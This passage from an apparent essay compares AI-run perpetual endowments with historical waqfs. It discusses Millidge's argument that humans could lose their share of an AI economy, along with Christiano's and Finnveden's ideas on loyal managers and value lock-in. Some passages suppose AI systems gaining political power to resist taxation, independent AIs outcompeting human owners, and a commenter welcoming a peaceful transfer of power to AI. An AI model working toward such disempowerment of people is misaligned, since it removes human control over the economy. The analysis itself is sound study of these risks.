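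Millidge gives several reasons. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, and landowners did not understand them well. Landowners also could not buy a share of everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that started small and reinvested their own profits. An industrialist knew better than the landlord how much a factory site was worth, so he could keep most of the gain. And investors had little control over the people who ran their companies. Millidge expects all these problems to be worse if AI systems run the companies and understand them better than the investors do.

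Millidge also argues that owners' losses compound. If each round of growth moves 1% of existing owners' share to newcomers, the owners keep 0.99^*n* of it after *n* rounds, or about half after 69. If they keep only half each time, which he thinks is closer to the historical figure, they have less than 1% of their original share after seven rounds.

This calculation assumes that wealth moves only from old owners to newcomers, but newcomers lose wealth to other people too. If 1% of the newcomers' share also moved back to the old owners in each round, each group would eventually hold half the wealth.

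In the comments on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* on the LessWrong forum, one reader objects that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Another answers that this counts only the families who survived, and asks about the French royals and the Qing dynasty. The heirs' wealth also does not contradict Millidge's main claim, which is about people's share of an AI economy. He thinks people could become much richer while that share shrank towards zero.

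Perpetual holdings, which Millidge does not mention, may also have contributed to the aristocracy's failure. Family entails covered much of the land in England, so a landowner who recognised the value of railways might have had no right to sell his fields and buy shares. AI-era investors without such restrictions could do better than the aristocrats.

The most important reply to Millidge on LessWrong is that if people can build AI systems that are completely loyal and just as capable as disloyal ones, owners would no longer be at a disadvantage against their managers. One commenter compares this to an Industrial Revolution in which aristocrats with a given percentage of the capital also had that percentage of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Christiano made a similar point ten years before Millidge, arguing that if some wealth always goes to lucky outsiders, an investor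 with 1% of the world's resources can own 1% of the AI systems that look for such luck.

So the disagreement is largely about whether loyalty would make an AI less competitive. If it would, human owners would lose ground to independent AI systems, and so would an old fund that insisted on a loyal manager. If not, Nora's fund could keep up with the new economy without anyone alive understanding its investments. People who owned shares could do the same, and they would keep the legal right to sell.

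### A fund that never spends

The largest difference between a waqf and an AI-run fund may be how they grow. Waqfs mostly spent their income and expanded through new gifts, although some in Bursa, such as the waqf of Orhan Gazi, saved a good deal. A founder could tell an AI to save all of the fund's income.

Suppose a fund earns 5% a year after inflation and the economy grows 3% a year. If the fund spends nothing, its size relative to the economy is multiplied by (1.05/1.03)^*T* after *T* years, or about 6.8 after a century. If it spends all its income, its capital stays the same while the economy grows, and after a century its relative size falls to (1/1.03)^100, or about a twentieth, of what it was.

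| Income spent | Growth of the fund | Relative size after 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 6.8 times | 47 times |
| 20% | 4% | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 40% | 3% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 60% | 2% | 0.38 times | 0.14 times |
| All | 0% | 0.05 times | 0.003 times |

A fund therefore has to save 60% of its income to maintain its share of the economy. A waqf that spent all its income feeding the poor would have become less important in a growing economy even if every manager had been honest. This mattered less in the slow-growing economy in which jurists designed the waqf.

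The calculation assumes that both rates stay constant for a century and that the fund pays no taxes or fees, receives no gifts and loses nothing to theft. These are generous assumptions. A yearly tax of 1.9% on the fund's assets would stop it from growing relative to the economy, and so, on average, would a 1.9% yearly risk of confiscation. Benjamin Franklin's two funds grew about 2% a year after inflation. If the economy grew at 3%, a fund with that record would lose more than half its relative size every century.

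A small fund would also take a long time to become powerful. If it began with a millionth of the country's wealth, and total wealth grew at the same rate as the economy, the fund would need about 480 years to reach 1%. Legislators would have plenty of time to notice it. England's 21-year limit on saving by charitable trusts would stop this growth early, if lawmakers kept the limit and applied it to other kinds of fund.

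Christiano asks why patient investors do not already own nearly everything, since in a simple model those who save the most should gradually overtake those who spend. He gives four reasons and expects AI to weaken each of them:

| Why patient wealth has not taken over | How AI might change this |
|---|---|
| People cannot fix the values of the next generation | Owners could choose the values of new AI systems |
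| Most income goes to workers as wages, so someone with 1% of the capital gets only about 0.3% of the world's output | Owners of AI workers would receive the income from their labour |
| Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes | AI systems might gain political representation and resist |
| Managers do not fully share the owner's values | An owner could design a manager that did |

Christiano's answer about taxes is the least convincing for a fund like Nora's. It requires AI systems to win political rights and use them to defend her wishes, and several American states have passed laws against AI personhood. Even if AI systems could vote, other people's systems might vote to tax her fund. Christiano considers the whole argument plausible but far from certain.

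A 5% return may also not be a permanent advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an essay arguing that after AI takes over all work, everybody will have about equally good AI investment advisers. Everyone's capital would then grow at the same rate, and the rich would stay richer than the poor by the same proportion forever. On that view, an AI manager could not beat the market, because the market would consist of similar AI managers.

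But the fund in the table can grow its share of capital without beating the market, because it saves while other owners spend. If all the other owners saved everything too, total capital would also grow at 5%, and the fund's share would stay the same. Even a fund that never spent anything could not outgrow the economy forever, because once it owned most of the capital, its return would be close to the return on the economy as a whole.

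Saving can also defeat the founder's purpose. Suppose the widow tells her AI to feed as many travellers as possible, and money saved this year always buys more bread next year. The AI would have a reason to wait every year, and no traveller would ever eat. To prevent this, she would have to set a date for spending the money or require the AI to spend a minimum amount each year, as American law does for private foundations. The minimum would slow the fund's growth, so an endowment that serves its founder's purpose is less likely to take over the economy than one that exists only to grow.

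### A flexible purpose without a vote

An intelligent manager could avoid many of the mistakes that Kuran attributes to static perpetuity. It would not heat an empty caravanserai just because the deed required it, or teach from a geography textbook that left out America. If the founder had explained her purpose, the manager could find new ways to serve it as the world changed.

However, it is not always clear when interpretation has become drift. The AI might move the widow's bread from the ford to the bridge, and a century later to a railway station. It might then decide that refugees are the travellers who need help most, and later that they need lawyers more than bread. Each step is sensible, but the widow might not recognise the result as the charity she endowed.

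Finnveden and colleagues recognize this difficulty. One of their remedies is to explain the current plan to a copy of the AI that knows only what the original knew, and ask whether it would object. Another is to give several copies the same facts in different orders and compare their answers. If the answers differ, a cautious institution could choose an option that is certainly not disastrous. These methods could catch a sudden change of purpose, but they are less useful when the founder had no settled view, because then there may be no correct answer for the copies to agree on.

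Resetting the manager also limits what it can learn from the living. Suppose people in the town persuade the AI that a clinic would help travellers more than bread. The widow, if she were alive, could change her mind and remember why. But if the AI's supervisors then reset it to protect her values, the next generation may have to make the case again.

The town may not want to help travellers at all. Its people could give the AI evidence about what the widow would have wanted, but their own wishes would count only if she had cared about them. A flexible AI would make her endowment more useful without giving them any control over it. In some ways they would have less control than people had over a waqf. Tenants in Istanbul and officials in Algiers could depart from founders' terms because managers and judges did not enforce every one. A perfectly faithful manager would prevent the thefts in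 Bursa, but it would also prevent these informal departures.

One commenter on Millidge's essay would not regret a peaceful transfer of power to AI. He thinks we may come to see AI systems as people who deserve a share in the future, as our children do. Christiano warns that AI systems might not be as generous towards others. In either case, a perfectly faithful manager would be using the power for a widow who had died centuries earlier, not for itself.

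The same technology could instead protect the control of living people. Finnveden and colleagues suggest it may be good for an institution to resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as a democratic vote. The widow could let the adults of the parish vote every twenty-five years on how to spend the mill's income. Her AI would guard the vote against a corrupt steward or a governor who wanted the money for his friends.

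The founder would have to choose to include that rule, or the law would have to require it. Waqf founders could have given their managers more discretion, but many had good reason to distrust them and so chose strict terms. A founder who trusted her AI completely might be more willing to give it discretion, but she would have no new reason to share control with the people of the parish.
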